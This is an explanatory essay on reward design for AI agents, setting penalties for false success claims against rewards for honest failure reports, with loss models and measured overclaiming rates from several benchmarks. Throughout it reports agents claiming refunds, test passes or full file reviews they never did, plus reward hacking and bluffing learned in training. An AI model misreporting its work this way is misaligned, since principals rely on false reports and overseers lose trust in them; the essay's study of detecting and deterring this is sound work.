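# How large the penalty for a false claim of success should be, compared with the reward for an honest failure report

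## The three outcomes of a task and what a pass-or-fail reward pays for each

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its attempts at tasks. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. An episode is one attempt, from the instruction to the closing message. The model's policy is how likely it is to take each possible action in each situation. Developers use reinforcement learning to train agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files or operate a company's software over many steps and then write a message about what they did.

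The grader is whatever sets the reward, such as a suite of software tests, a second language model or a person. Graders differ in what they look at. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, separates the transcript, the full log of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent can end a transcript with "Your flight has been booked" while the airline's database holds no reservation. Someone who reads only the closing message cannot tell whether the reservation exists. The principal, a term from economics, is the person or organisation that the agent works for and that bears the loss if the message is false.

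### Three ways for a task to end

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, run the program's test suite and report back. If the agent fixes the bug, runs the tests and correctly reports that they pass, the outcome is a true success. If it can't get the test suite to start and reports that the change is untested, the outcome is an honest failure report. If it reports that all tests pass without having run them, the outcome is a false success claim. The claim is still false if the untested code works, because the developer asked for a tested change and will act as if they received one.

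Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, built a training task around this temptation. The agent is given 17 tests and must write a small library that sorts software version numbers. Correct code passes 16 of the tests and fails the other, which relies on another team's data file that contains an ordering error. The agent must report whether its last test run passed or failed, and the instructions warn that the reader will read only the report. The truthful answer is "failed", but writing "passed" after a failed run, or without running the tests at all, is the easy way to look finished. The grader gives 0 to a report written without running the tests, even when the code is correct.

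In the second case, the principal wants an action. A retailer's customer-service agent has to refund a shopper. It can issue the refund and say so, say that it can't and hand the shopper over to a person, or say that the refund is on its way when it never issued one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund to a customer's card when the database had no record of it. A crash or a refusal would have alerted somebody, but after a false confirmation the customer believes the matter is closed and nobody at the company has a reason to check.

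### What pass or fail pays

Ghosh points out that public training environments for agents mostly compute the reward from the end of the episode, by running tests on the final code or comparing a database with its expected state. The simplest such reward is pass or fail, with 1 if the grader accepts the result and 0 otherwise. The customer-service benchmark that Advani studied scores its runs this way, so an agent that admits it could not issue a refund and an agent that falsely claims it did both get 0.

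Scoring false claims of success and honest failure reports equally would already teach the agent a poor lesson, but a pass-or-fail reward favors the false claims, because graders miss some of them. If an agent cannot finish a task and admits it, it earns 0. If it fakes success and the grader passes one fake in five, it earns 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.2. A grader that catches 99% of fakes narrows the gap, but faking still averages 0.01. Since 0 is the lowest score available, an agent caught faking scores no worse than one that admits failure.

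The training algorithm turns that difference into behaviour. The experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) used GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same task, compares each score with the group's average and reinforces the attempts above it. If a group of ten attempts at the impossible task contains five honest reports and five fakes, and one fake passes, the average score is 0.1. The successful fake sits 0.9 above the average, and the other nine attempts sit 0.1 below it. In total, the fakes receive a push of +0.5 and the honest reports a push of −0.5. Under pass or fail, an honest report's score of 0 is never above the average, so training either discourages it or, when the whole group scores 0, leaves it alone.

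Bottman and Oblomkov tested how well such a comparison of rewards predicts what a model learns. In their coding task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" gets a fixed reward *b* without any check, so a model that bluffs on a buggy function is always rewarded. The answer "buggy" gets *r*, but only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails, which it does with probability *p*. Honesty should survive when *pr* is larger than *b*. Across seven conditions with small open models, no run with *pr* above *b* collapsed into bluffing. Runs with *pr* below *b* tended to collapse unless the model's honest attempts improved fast enough. Under a pass-or-fail reward, an agent facing a task beyond its ability can't recover this way, because its honest report gets 0 however well it is written. Kalai and colleagues made a related argument in 2025 about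 tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

Under some graders, a false claim of success carries no risk. *EnvOpt* (2026) records two attempts at delivering audio clips in which the agent tried a delivery route before it had permission and the tool rejected the call. One agent apologised and acknowledged the failed attempt, while the other said that it had delivered the bundle. Both received full reward because the automatically generated grader checked only the final state, not how the agent had described it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) shows the extreme case in a formal model. If nobody verifies the outcome and the bonus depends on what the agent claims, any positive bonus makes "success" the best report, whatever happened.

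There is also evidence that heavy training makes a model's honesty depend more on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of a model saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty; the other set swaps the two preferences. They gave the copies a coding task that a model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The choice of documents had little effect on how honestly the early version behaved, but a large effect on the late version.

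These rewards determine which behavior is encouraged, but how much an agent fakes success depends on the rest of its training. The security start-up Gray Swan measured reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task, and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These are not rates of false reporting, because reward hacking is a wider category than false claims of success.

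### Deterring fakes and tracking the loss

The obvious fix is a three-way reward, which scores an honest failure report differently from a false claim that the grader catches. Suppose true success scores 1, honest failure scores 0, and a caught false claim scores −*P*. If the grader misses one false claim in five, a false claim averages 0.2 − 0.8*P*. Making one is then worse than admitting failure once *P* exceeds 0.25, or a quarter of the reward for success. If honest failure scores 0.1, the penalty only has to exceed 0.125. With honest failure at 0 and a grader that catches only one false claim in ten, the penalty has to exceed 9.

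This aim is deterrence. An advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know anything about the principal's losses. Deterrence works on an agent that knows it has failed, but agents are often unsure whether they have. An agent may have run half the tests, or received an ambiguous reply from the payment system, and think it 70% likely that the work is done.

Suppose that relying on a false claim of success harms the principal four times as much as finished work helps, with an honest failure report counted as zero. A claim that is 70% likely to be true then has an expected value to the principal of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so a failure report would be better. Now suppose the agent is penalized 0.3 for a false claim that is caught, which is enough to deter outright fakes. If 80% of false claims are caught and the rest get the full reward of 1, a false claim averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.04.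 The 70% claim then averages about 0.69, so the agent gets a higher reward by making it than by reporting failure. The same is true of any claim with more than about a 4% chance of being right.

For the agent's choice to match the principal's interest, a false claim has to lower the reward by as much as it hurts the principal. A false claim must then average −4, and the agent gains by claiming success only when the probability that it succeeded is above 4/5. A reward that matches a real loss also deters faking, provided that the penalty makes up for the fakes the grader misses, because a false claim then averages less than an admission of failure. But a penalty large enough to deter faking may still be too small to match the loss. A developer who expects false claims only from agents that know they have failed can use the smaller penalty, but one whose agents often act on partial evidence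 needs to estimate the loss.

### Faking and honest mistakes

A shopper who doesn't get a refund loses the same amount whether the agent invented the refund or misread a reply from the payment system. Intent is also hard to establish from outside. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined false and unsupported claims from real programming sessions and found them alongside genuine edits and passing tests. In one session the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated received nothing. That looks more like a mistake than a fabrication.

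*Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) separates hacking from honest failure by whether the agent was gaming the score, which doesn't always match whether its report is accurate. In one example, an agent reconciling orders with delivery records worked from real evidence and recorded all six orders, but it got two quantities wrong, left a third entry without evidence and marked everything complete. The paper classes this as honest failure, yet the report overstates the work, and a principal who relied on it would suffer the loss from a false claim of success. An agent that gamed the score by dropping awkward orders from its scope could still submit a report that was literally true.

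Bottman and Oblomkov studied a model that had collapsed into bluffing on a logic task. A simple classifier they had fitted to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning could still recover the right answer, so the model had kept the information but stopped reporting it.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting work in the final response that the evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. This definition is convenient for setting a penalty because it requires no inference about intent. The same deduction can apply to a deliberate false claim and to a mistake, though its effect on the agent differs between the two.

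Once the penalty makes a deliberate fake average less reward than admitting failure, increasing it has little further effect, because the agent has no real chance of being right. In an honest mistake, the agent had grounds for its claim, and the penalty affects how much evidence it needs before claiming success. Suppose it is 90% likely to be right and could run one more check that would settle the matter. Under a pass-or-fail reward, with one false claim in five getting through, claiming success at once averages 0.92. Checking first, and admitting failure if the check finds one, averages 0.90, so honesty after checking lowers the agent's reward unless the check leads to a repair. If a false claim averages −4 instead, claiming at once averages 0.5, while checking first still averages 0.90, which is 0.4 more.

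When success is 90% likely and no further check is possible, the agent should still claim success, though one such claim in ten will be false. The principal should want the penalty to leave those errors in place, since the claims gain 0.5 on average. The agent doesn't need to compute a probability for this to work. Training averages the scores over situations that look alike to the model, so if claims in some kind of situation are true only 70% of the time, the policy gradually learns not to make them there. It can learn this only if something in the transcript distinguishes those situations from the ones where claims are more reliable.

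### Notation and the order of the job

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | honest-failure reward | what an honest failure report earns, on a scale where true success earns 1 |
| *P* | penalty | the deduction for a false success claim that the grader catches; the episode scores −*P* |
| ρ | loss ratio | what the principal loses by getting a false success claim instead of an honest failure report, divided by what it gains by getting finished work instead of that report |
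| *d* | catch rate | the share of false success claims that the training grader detects |
| *f* | false-flag rate | the share of true successes that the training grader wrongly marks as false |
| *q* | discovery rate | the share of false success claims that people or systems find in real use before anyone relies on them |

The claim threshold is the probability of being right above which claiming success has a higher expected reward than reporting failure. When rewards track the loss, it equals ρ/(1+ρ), or 4/5 in the example with a loss ratio of 4. The catch rate, *q*, and the discovery rate, *d*, are easy to confuse. A developer who reruns the tests before merging a change raises *q*, which lowers the loss from a false claim, but this doesn't change *d*. The discovery rate depends on the grader in training and determines how often a fake goes unpenalized there.

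Setting the three values then goes in this order:

1. Measure how often the agent makes false success claims, and on which tasks.
2. Estimate what the principal loses when it relies on one, allowing for *q*, and express the result as ρ.
3. Convert ρ into a penalty for a grader that makes no errors.
4. Correct that penalty for the real grader's *d* and *f*.
5. Set *h* high enough to make admission worthwhile, but low enough that the agent does not turn to false failure reports, in which it says that a task is impossible when it could have done it.
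6. Train the agent on these values.
7. Test it on cases where the true outcome is known, including fakes that the training grader would have missed.

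## Measuring how often agents claim work they did not do

A shopper who reads that a refund is on its way needs to know how likely that message is to be false. The relevant measure is the per-claim rate, the share of all success claims that are false. Most published studies instead measure the per-failure rate, the share of failed tasks that an agent reported as successes. The two rates can differ greatly, because an agent that seldom fails makes few false claims even if it reports every failure as a success.

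### Failures that agents reported as successes

Advani examined 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agents ran on eight models from around the start of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 1,730 of the runs, the database ended in the wrong state.

To find out how the agents had reported those failures, Advani searched each closing message for phrases that signal completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and phrases that signal an admission or a handoff, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". A message with only completion phrases counted as a false success, one with only admission or handoff phrases as an honest failure, and one with both or neither as ambiguous. The search found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. In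 a manual check of 200 runs from the two unambiguous classes, the human label matched the automatic one 91.5% of the time.

False successes made up 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to use that reasoning to argue that an action should have worked rather than to check whether it had.

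Advani suggests that the telecom result arises because the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database, and the customer has to rely on what the agent says. This explanation is tentative because tau2-bench has only one domain where the customer can check, that domain produced just 15 false successes, and telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too. If it is right, a company could reduce false claims by letting customers see the refund record, without changing any reward.

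The second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem of interpreting prose. Its agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and enter "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. Two of the four agent designs always entered "success", so Advani left them out. The other two made an entry in 1,879 failed runs, and 1,425 of those entries (75.8%) were "success". These agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which all date from 2023 or 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. But it does show that false success claims are not merely a product of the phrase search.

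### The share of success claims that are false

Advani's counts can be converted to a per-claim rate. The airline agents completed 1,404 tasks correctly and failed 393, and they falsely claimed success in about 177 (45%) of the failures. If every correct run also ended in a success claim, the agents made about 1,581 such claims, of which about 11% were false. The table repeats the calculation for the other two domains.

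| Domain | True successes | False successes | Ambiguous failures | Share of success claims that are false | The same share if every ambiguous failure was a success claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 177 | 67 | 11.2% | 14.8% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 424 | 215 | 11.9% | 16.9% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 15 | 80 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The ambiguous cases matter most in telecom, where they could raise the rate sixfold. Some are surely harmless, such as "You have been transferred to a human agent", an honest handoff that counts as ambiguous because "have been" is on the list of completion phrases. But "I am sorry for the delay, your refund has been processed" also counts as ambiguous, and a customer would read it as a success claim.

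The true rates could also be higher. Advani classified the closing messages of failed runs only, so we don't know how many correct runs ended without a success claim. If one in ten did, the airline rate would be 12.3% instead of 11.2%.

At a loss ratio of 4, the claim threshold is 80%, so the average airline claim is well worth acting on. At a loss ratio of 8, the principal would roughly break even by acting on it. The per-failure rate of 45% isn't enough to decide whether to act on a claim, because it doesn't account for how often the agent fails.

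Suppose an agent fails a share *u* of its tasks, claims success on a share *s* of those failures, and always claims success when it has succeeded. The share of its success claims that are false is then

*us* / (*us* + 1 − *u*).

The airline agents failed 22% of their tasks, and *s* was 45%. With the same *s*, about 31% of an agent's success claims would be false if it failed half its tasks, and about 2% if it failed one task in twenty. The AppWorld agents failed most of their tasks, so *s* is nearly the same as the share of their success claims that were false. The two designs that Advani kept entered "success" 2,014 times, and 71% of those entries were false.

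Newer agents still vary a great deal. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot. At the end of an attempt, the agent could state whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 54 true success claims and 3 false ones, a per-claim rate of 5%. Claude Opus 5 made 36 true claims and 13 false ones, a rate of 27%, and its rate was the same with different control software. The per-failure rates are closer, at 15% for Astra and 34% for Opus. Astra has a larger advantage on the per-claim rate because it also failed less often.

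How often agents claim work they did not do can depend as much on the environment as on the model. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan et al., 2026) added obstacles to working copies of websites, such as a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. It tested six agents that read web pages as text. Depending on the model, 54–85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. Declaring a task finished is not quite the same as claiming success, but a user would probably treat it that way. Four of the six agents declared nearly every run finished, so users could learn almost nothing from the declaration about whether a run had succeeded.

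### Model judges against simple text classifiers

A developer with no database to check might ask a second language model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent finished the task. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with five prompts. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, and adding the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help.

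The judges relied on confident wording. When Advani used their scores to separate false successes from honest failures, AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, far below chance. Both groups of agents had failed, but the judges rated those that admitted it as more suspicious. Using such a judge as a grader in training would be dangerous, because it would reward the agent for sounding as if it had finished the task.

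Simple text classifiers did much better than the judges. One, which adds up weights for each word and word pair, reached an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks not in its training data. A classifier built from decision trees reached 0.83. If a company could inspect only 10% of its runs by hand, the decision-tree classifier would pick out 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier picked would be false alarms.

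The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers. Advani defined false successes as containing a completion phrase and no admission phrase, but did not filter the true successes this way, so a classifier can score better by recognizing these phrases. When Advani removed the closing messages, AUROC dropped only from 0.93 to 0.92, so the phrases can't account for most of the result.

A principal needs to tell false success claims from true ones, and the classifiers' AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld does not measure that. The test data contained only failed runs, so the classifiers were separating false successes from honest failures, which a principal can already do by reading the agent's own "success" or "fail" entry.

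The classifiers also perform worse in a domain they weren't trained on. When Advani trained them on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or vice versa, AUROC fell to about 0.7. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, the word-weighting classifier recovered to around 0.8. Someone has to label those examples without relying on the classifier, so classifiers can help people choose which runs to inspect but can't replace the inspection.

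### Reviews that agents reported as complete

A database can confirm that a refund exists, but not that an agent read the files it was asked to review. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, released in September 2026, for this kind of review work. Its five tasks are a security audit of a billing service, an infrastructure review, a release check, the vetting of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents. Twelve agents attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, leaving 1,140 runs. Each task's files fit in the context window (the text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models.

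The researchers measured coverage from the transcripts. For each file, they listed the lines that appear in no other file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of a tool that the agent or one of its helper agents had used. This test is generous because one line of a long file is enough. A model judge then compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had claimed a full review, disclosed the gap or left it unmentioned. When the researchers repeated each judgment eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases.

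The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews they claimed to have read everything, in another 27.5% they did not mention the gap, and in only 19.6% did they disclose it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

Before the runs, the researchers planted defects in the files, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. Unread files explain much of the difference. Agents reported 83% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, and 2% of the rest. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was partial.

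OverclaimBench also allows a rough conversion to the per-claim rate. The agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs, and they touched every file in only 366, so at least 53% of their claims of a complete review were false. (It is a coincidence that this nearly equals the 52.8% above.)

The per-failure and per-claim rates can move in opposite directions. In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required helper agents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600. With helpers, the share of incomplete reviews that hid the gap, by a false claim or by silence, rose from 81% to 94%. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, so among reviews that either covered every file or hid a gap, the share with a hidden gap fell from 52% to 31%. A reader could therefore trust the reports more when helpers were used, although the per-failure rate alone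 would suggest the opposite.

These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers chose long tasks with scattered evidence partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce false claims, and they warn against applying the rates to agent tasks in general.

### Why training might produce false claims

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training may reward the appearance of finished work. A grader that sees only a polished summary may score a claim of full coverage above an honest note about unread files, in which case training penalizes disclosure. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and false claims would appear only when the work became long or tedious.

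The researchers did not test whether such pressure causes the false claims, which they say was beyond the scope of their work. They cite OpenAI, which blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, yet they still hid what they had left undone in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

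If graders are rewarding good-looking summaries, a penalty for false claims will work only when the grader can see evidence of what the agent did. If the training tasks were too easy, training needs to include some tasks that the agent fails, because the penalty has no effect when every claim is true.

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt described a similar pattern in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He called it "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that an AI tries to look as if it has performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He drew mainly on his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one example, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a style of code that can pause and resume its work, and then test the result. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running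 the new code. In its report, it described the old code as kept for compatibility. When asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

Greenblatt often got such admissions just by asking, which suggests that the agent could have reported accurately from the start. Like Smyth and colleagues, Greenblatt suspects that the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks contributes to the problem. The essay gives no overall rate, and Greenblatt acknowledges that long, unsupervised runs on very difficult tasks are not typical use and that a lack of ability may explain some of the examples.

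Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) followed up on Greenblatt's idea by looking for the behaviour in records of real programming work. A model judge compared the agent's statements with the evidence in the transcript and found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset. It rated 1.8% of the sessions as severe, for example because the agent had invented test results or untested code had gone live. The overselling rate was 5.7% in the research group's own sessions. A session counted as overselling if it contained a single unsupported claim, and a session can contain dozens of claims, so the per-claim rate is probably much lower.

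### Measuring the rate on one's own tasks

The per-claim rates above range from below 1% in telecom to 71% in AppWorld, so a developer can't use a figure from a published study. The sample should match the mix of tasks the agent will do, because too many hard tasks would raise the failure rate and therefore the per-claim rate.

The developer then has to establish what happened without relying on anything the agent wrote. For a refund, the developer can look up the payment record and check the customer and the amount. For a bug fix, the developer can rerun the tests on the delivered code and check the log to see whether the agent ran them on its final version. Passing these checks may not be enough. Yang and colleagues found a case where an agent's build succeeded although the changed component did not cover the workflow the user wanted.

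Someone who doesn't know whether each run succeeded should sort the reports from both successful and failed runs. Runs that ended without a report need their own category. When Lyu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, 18 of its 41 failed attempts hit a limit before the agent made any claim.

Ambiguous reports need a category too. In OverclaimBench, one GPT-5.6 agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had looked inside only 136 of them. The loss from such a report depends on what the reader does next, so a practical test is to show a sample to the people who would normally receive them and ask whether they would treat the work as done.

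Suppose a team samples 500 coding tasks and gets these counts:

| | Agent claims success | Ambiguous report | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done | 390 | 10 | 0 |
| Work not done | 40 | 15 | 45 |

Of the agent's 430 success claims, 40 were false, a per-claim rate of 9.3%. If readers took all 25 ambiguous reports as success claims, the rate would be 55 out of 455, or 12.1%. Chance adds a similar amount of uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval around 9.3% runs from about 7% to 12%. With a tenth as many tasks, the interval would run from about 4% to 22%, which is too wide to be much use.

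The team should also split the count by type of task. Suppose 300 of the success claims concerned small bug fixes and 10 of those were false, while the other 130 concerned large restructuring jobs and 30 of those were false. The false-claim rates are then 3% and 23%. With a loss ratio of 4, the threshold is 80%. A success claim about a bug fix is 97% likely to be true, but one about a restructuring job is only 77% likely to be true, so on average the principal would be better off if the agent reported failure on those jobs. The team could not see this from the overall rate of 9.3%.

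## Estimating what is lost when a false claim is relied on

The loss from a false claim of success depends on whether someone discovers that the claim is false before relying on it, so an estimate needs the loss in each case and the probability of each.

### The loss model

Let *K* be the cost of a false claim that somebody discovers before relying on it, which is mostly checking and redoing the work. Let *L* be the cost of one that somebody does rely on, including damage, repair, lost time and lost trust. With a discovery rate of *q*, the expected loss from a false claim is

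*D* = (1 − *q*)*L* + *qK*.

The training grader's catch rate, *d*, plays no part here.

Let *V* be the value of finished work and *F* the value of an honest failure report. *F* is often slightly negative, because the principal has waited and still has no result. All four amounts need the same starting point, which here is never having given the agent the task. Getting a false claim instead of an honest failure report then costs the principal *F* + *D*, and getting finished work instead of that report gains it *V* − *F*. The loss ratio is

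ρ = (*F* + *D*) / (*V* − *F*).

A success claim with probability *p* of being true is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* on average. This exceeds *F* when *p* is above the claim threshold, (*F* + *D*)/(*V* + *D*), which equals ρ/(1 + ρ).

The table applies the model to the bug fix and the refund. The amounts are illustrative.

| | Coding case | Refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of finished work, *V* | $1,000 | $20 |
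| Value of an honest failure report, *F* | −$100 | −$2 |
| Cost of a false claim relied on, *L* | $12,000 | $150 |
| Cost of a false claim found first, *K* | $300 | $10 |
| Discovery rate, *q* | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss, *D* | $3,810 | $122 |
| Loss ratio, ρ | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Claim threshold | 77% | 85% |

A false refund message does far less damage than a false test report, but its loss ratio is higher because the retailer discovers only one false message in five before the customer relies on it. If the retailer discovered false messages at the coding team's rate of 0.7, the loss ratio would be only 2.3.

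If the retailer looked up each refund before the message went out, *q* would rise to 0.9, *D* would fall to $24 and ρ would fall to 1. The agent would then need to be only 50% sure before claiming success, and a much smaller penalty would be enough. But the retailer has to check true claims as well as false ones, and if each check costs $1, ρ is 1.1 instead of 1. The check is worth its cost only if false claims are common enough. If 12% of success claims are false, as in Advani's retail tasks, the check saves about $12 per claim. At the telecom rate of 0.4%, it saves 39 cents per claim, which is less than the $1 it costs.

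### Estimating the smaller quantities

For *V*, a team can use what it would pay a contractor for the finished work. For *F*, it can estimate the cost of the delay and reduce that cost if the agent's report explains what blocked it. Precision matters little here, because even if an honest failure report in the coding case cost nothing, ρ would rise only from 3.4 to 3.8.

Yang and colleagues provide a starting point for *K*. They measured how long a coding agent spent explaining, correcting and repairing in 286 cases where a user challenged its report and the agent admitted the problem. The mean was 12.7 minutes and the median 5.6, and a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. Estimating an expected loss requires the mean, and using the median instead would underestimate it by more than half. These times exclude the gaps in which the user was reading, testing or typing. Users took 4.3 further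 turns on average, so their time probably makes up most of *K*.

The discovery rate is harder to estimate, because a false claim that nobody notices leaves no record. The team needs to start from an audit that establishes the truth independently, like the sample of 500 coding tasks described earlier, and then trace what happened to each false claim. Suppose that developers discovered 28 of the 40 false claims in that sample before merging and relied on the other 12. Then *q* is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.82. If nobody had noticed 8 of those 12, the team's incident log would contain only 32 false claims, 28 of them found before merging. Estimated from the log, *q* would be 0.88, and ρ would be 1.5 instead of 3.4.

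The audit should also record the kind of situation in which each claim was made, because people may be least likely to check when a mistake would do the most harm. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, describes a coding agent that, whenever it was told something was broken in production, started pushing straight to the main branch, bypassing failing checks and merging before the tests had passed. Of the 64 incidents in the developer's log, 31 are labelled "speed over verification", which includes declaring a fix complete without checking it.

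Averaging *q* and *L* separately hides this pattern. Suppose half of a team's false claims come from routine work, where *q* is 0.9 and *L* is $4,000, and half from emergencies, where *q* is 0.5 and *L* is $20,000. The averages are 0.7 and $12,000, the same as in the coding case, and they give a ρ of 3.4. Calculating the loss for each half and then averaging the two losses gives a ρ of 4.8.

### What makes a relied-on claim expensive

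*L* usually grows the longer the false claim goes undiscovered. Microsoft introduces its agent benchmark ThinkingBox with the example of a travel agent that tells a customer it has added a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The field in the booking is still empty, and the customer finds out at check-in. One phone call would have fixed the problem a day after the conversation, but by then the hotel may have no quiet room left.

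Some losses grow at a steady rate, so they are easy to estimate. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Code set up cloud services for a small development dataset and chose an enterprise-grade database without warning the developer. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for something that should have cost about $30. This was more a silent omission than a false claim, but the loss can be calculated in the same way. At roughly $400 a month, it depends almost entirely on how long the problem goes unnoticed.

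Reversibility matters as much as time. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 16,118 episodes, drawn from 20,574 real sessions, in which a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent. In 23% of the episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. In 90.5% of all the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and in 8.4% the damage was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes (0.07%), 5 of which affected something outside the project. When a team estimates *L*, it can therefore begin by asking whether the agent's work leaves its own systems, because a company can't recall an email or a payment the way it can revert a commit.

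Those percentages are a better guide to *K* than to *L*. They include only episodes in which the developer noticed the problem and said so in the conversation, so they leave out the false claims that developers believed.

A third component of *L* is later work built on the false result. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent miscounted the items on a project's to-do list and wrote the wrong total into the file that records the project's state. Correcting it took a separate pull request. A wrong total does little harm, but agents that resume a long job read such files to find out what is already done. A team can estimate this loss by listing everything that used the false result before the error was found, then estimating the hours needed to redo it.

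Lost trust is the hardest part to put in dollars. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40% of users' messages about a false report, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. One workable way to estimate lost trust is to add up the cost of the extra checking that follows. If a developer responds to one false report by rechecking the next 50 reports at $20 each, that adds $1,000 to *L*.

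### Do late-found defects cost many times more?

One shortcut is to estimate *L* as a multiple of *K*. Many software engineers believe that a defect costs about 100 times more to fix if it survives until late in a project. False success claims can hide defects, as they did in OverclaimBench, and people then stop looking for them, so *L* might be 100 times *K*.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested the belief that defects take much longer to resolve the later they are found, using data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. For each defect, developers had logged the phase that introduced it, the phase that removed it, and the time spent. Resolution time did not climb steeply with the distance between the two phases. Defects from the coding phase took a median of 10 minutes to resolve in code review and 13 minutes in system testing. The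 only median increase that was statistically distinct from the rest was for defects introduced in planning, which took 8 minutes to resolve in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. Even among the slowest tenth of defects, no increase exceeded a factor of 3.

Menzies and colleagues also traced the belief's origin and found that nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which drew on large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s. One later paper supports the claim with a table of nine sources, but only Boehm's book rests on real project data, and several of the others are made-up examples. Some independent evidence supports large ratios, including figures of 117 and 137 that engineers from IBM and Toshiba reported for large projects, but the underlying data are not available.

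The study does not show that late discovery does little harm. The projects were mostly small, with a median length of about two months, and all used a method that emphasises early reviews. More importantly, the records stop before delivery, whereas the IBM and Toshiba ratios compare defects found early with those found after delivery, which are the closest parallel to a false claim that somebody has relied on. The study also measured only repair effort, so it would not capture an outage or a lost customer.

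The choice of multiplier matters a great deal. In the coding case, setting *L* at 3 times *K* gives $900 and a ρ of 0.35, while 100 times *K* gives $30,000 and a ρ of 8.3. Neither multiplier is a sound basis for a penalty. The evidence suggests that repair effort alone would seldom justify an *L* of $12,000, which is 40 times *K*. A team that uses such a figure should be able to name the other losses it includes, such as four hours of downtime at a known cost per hour.

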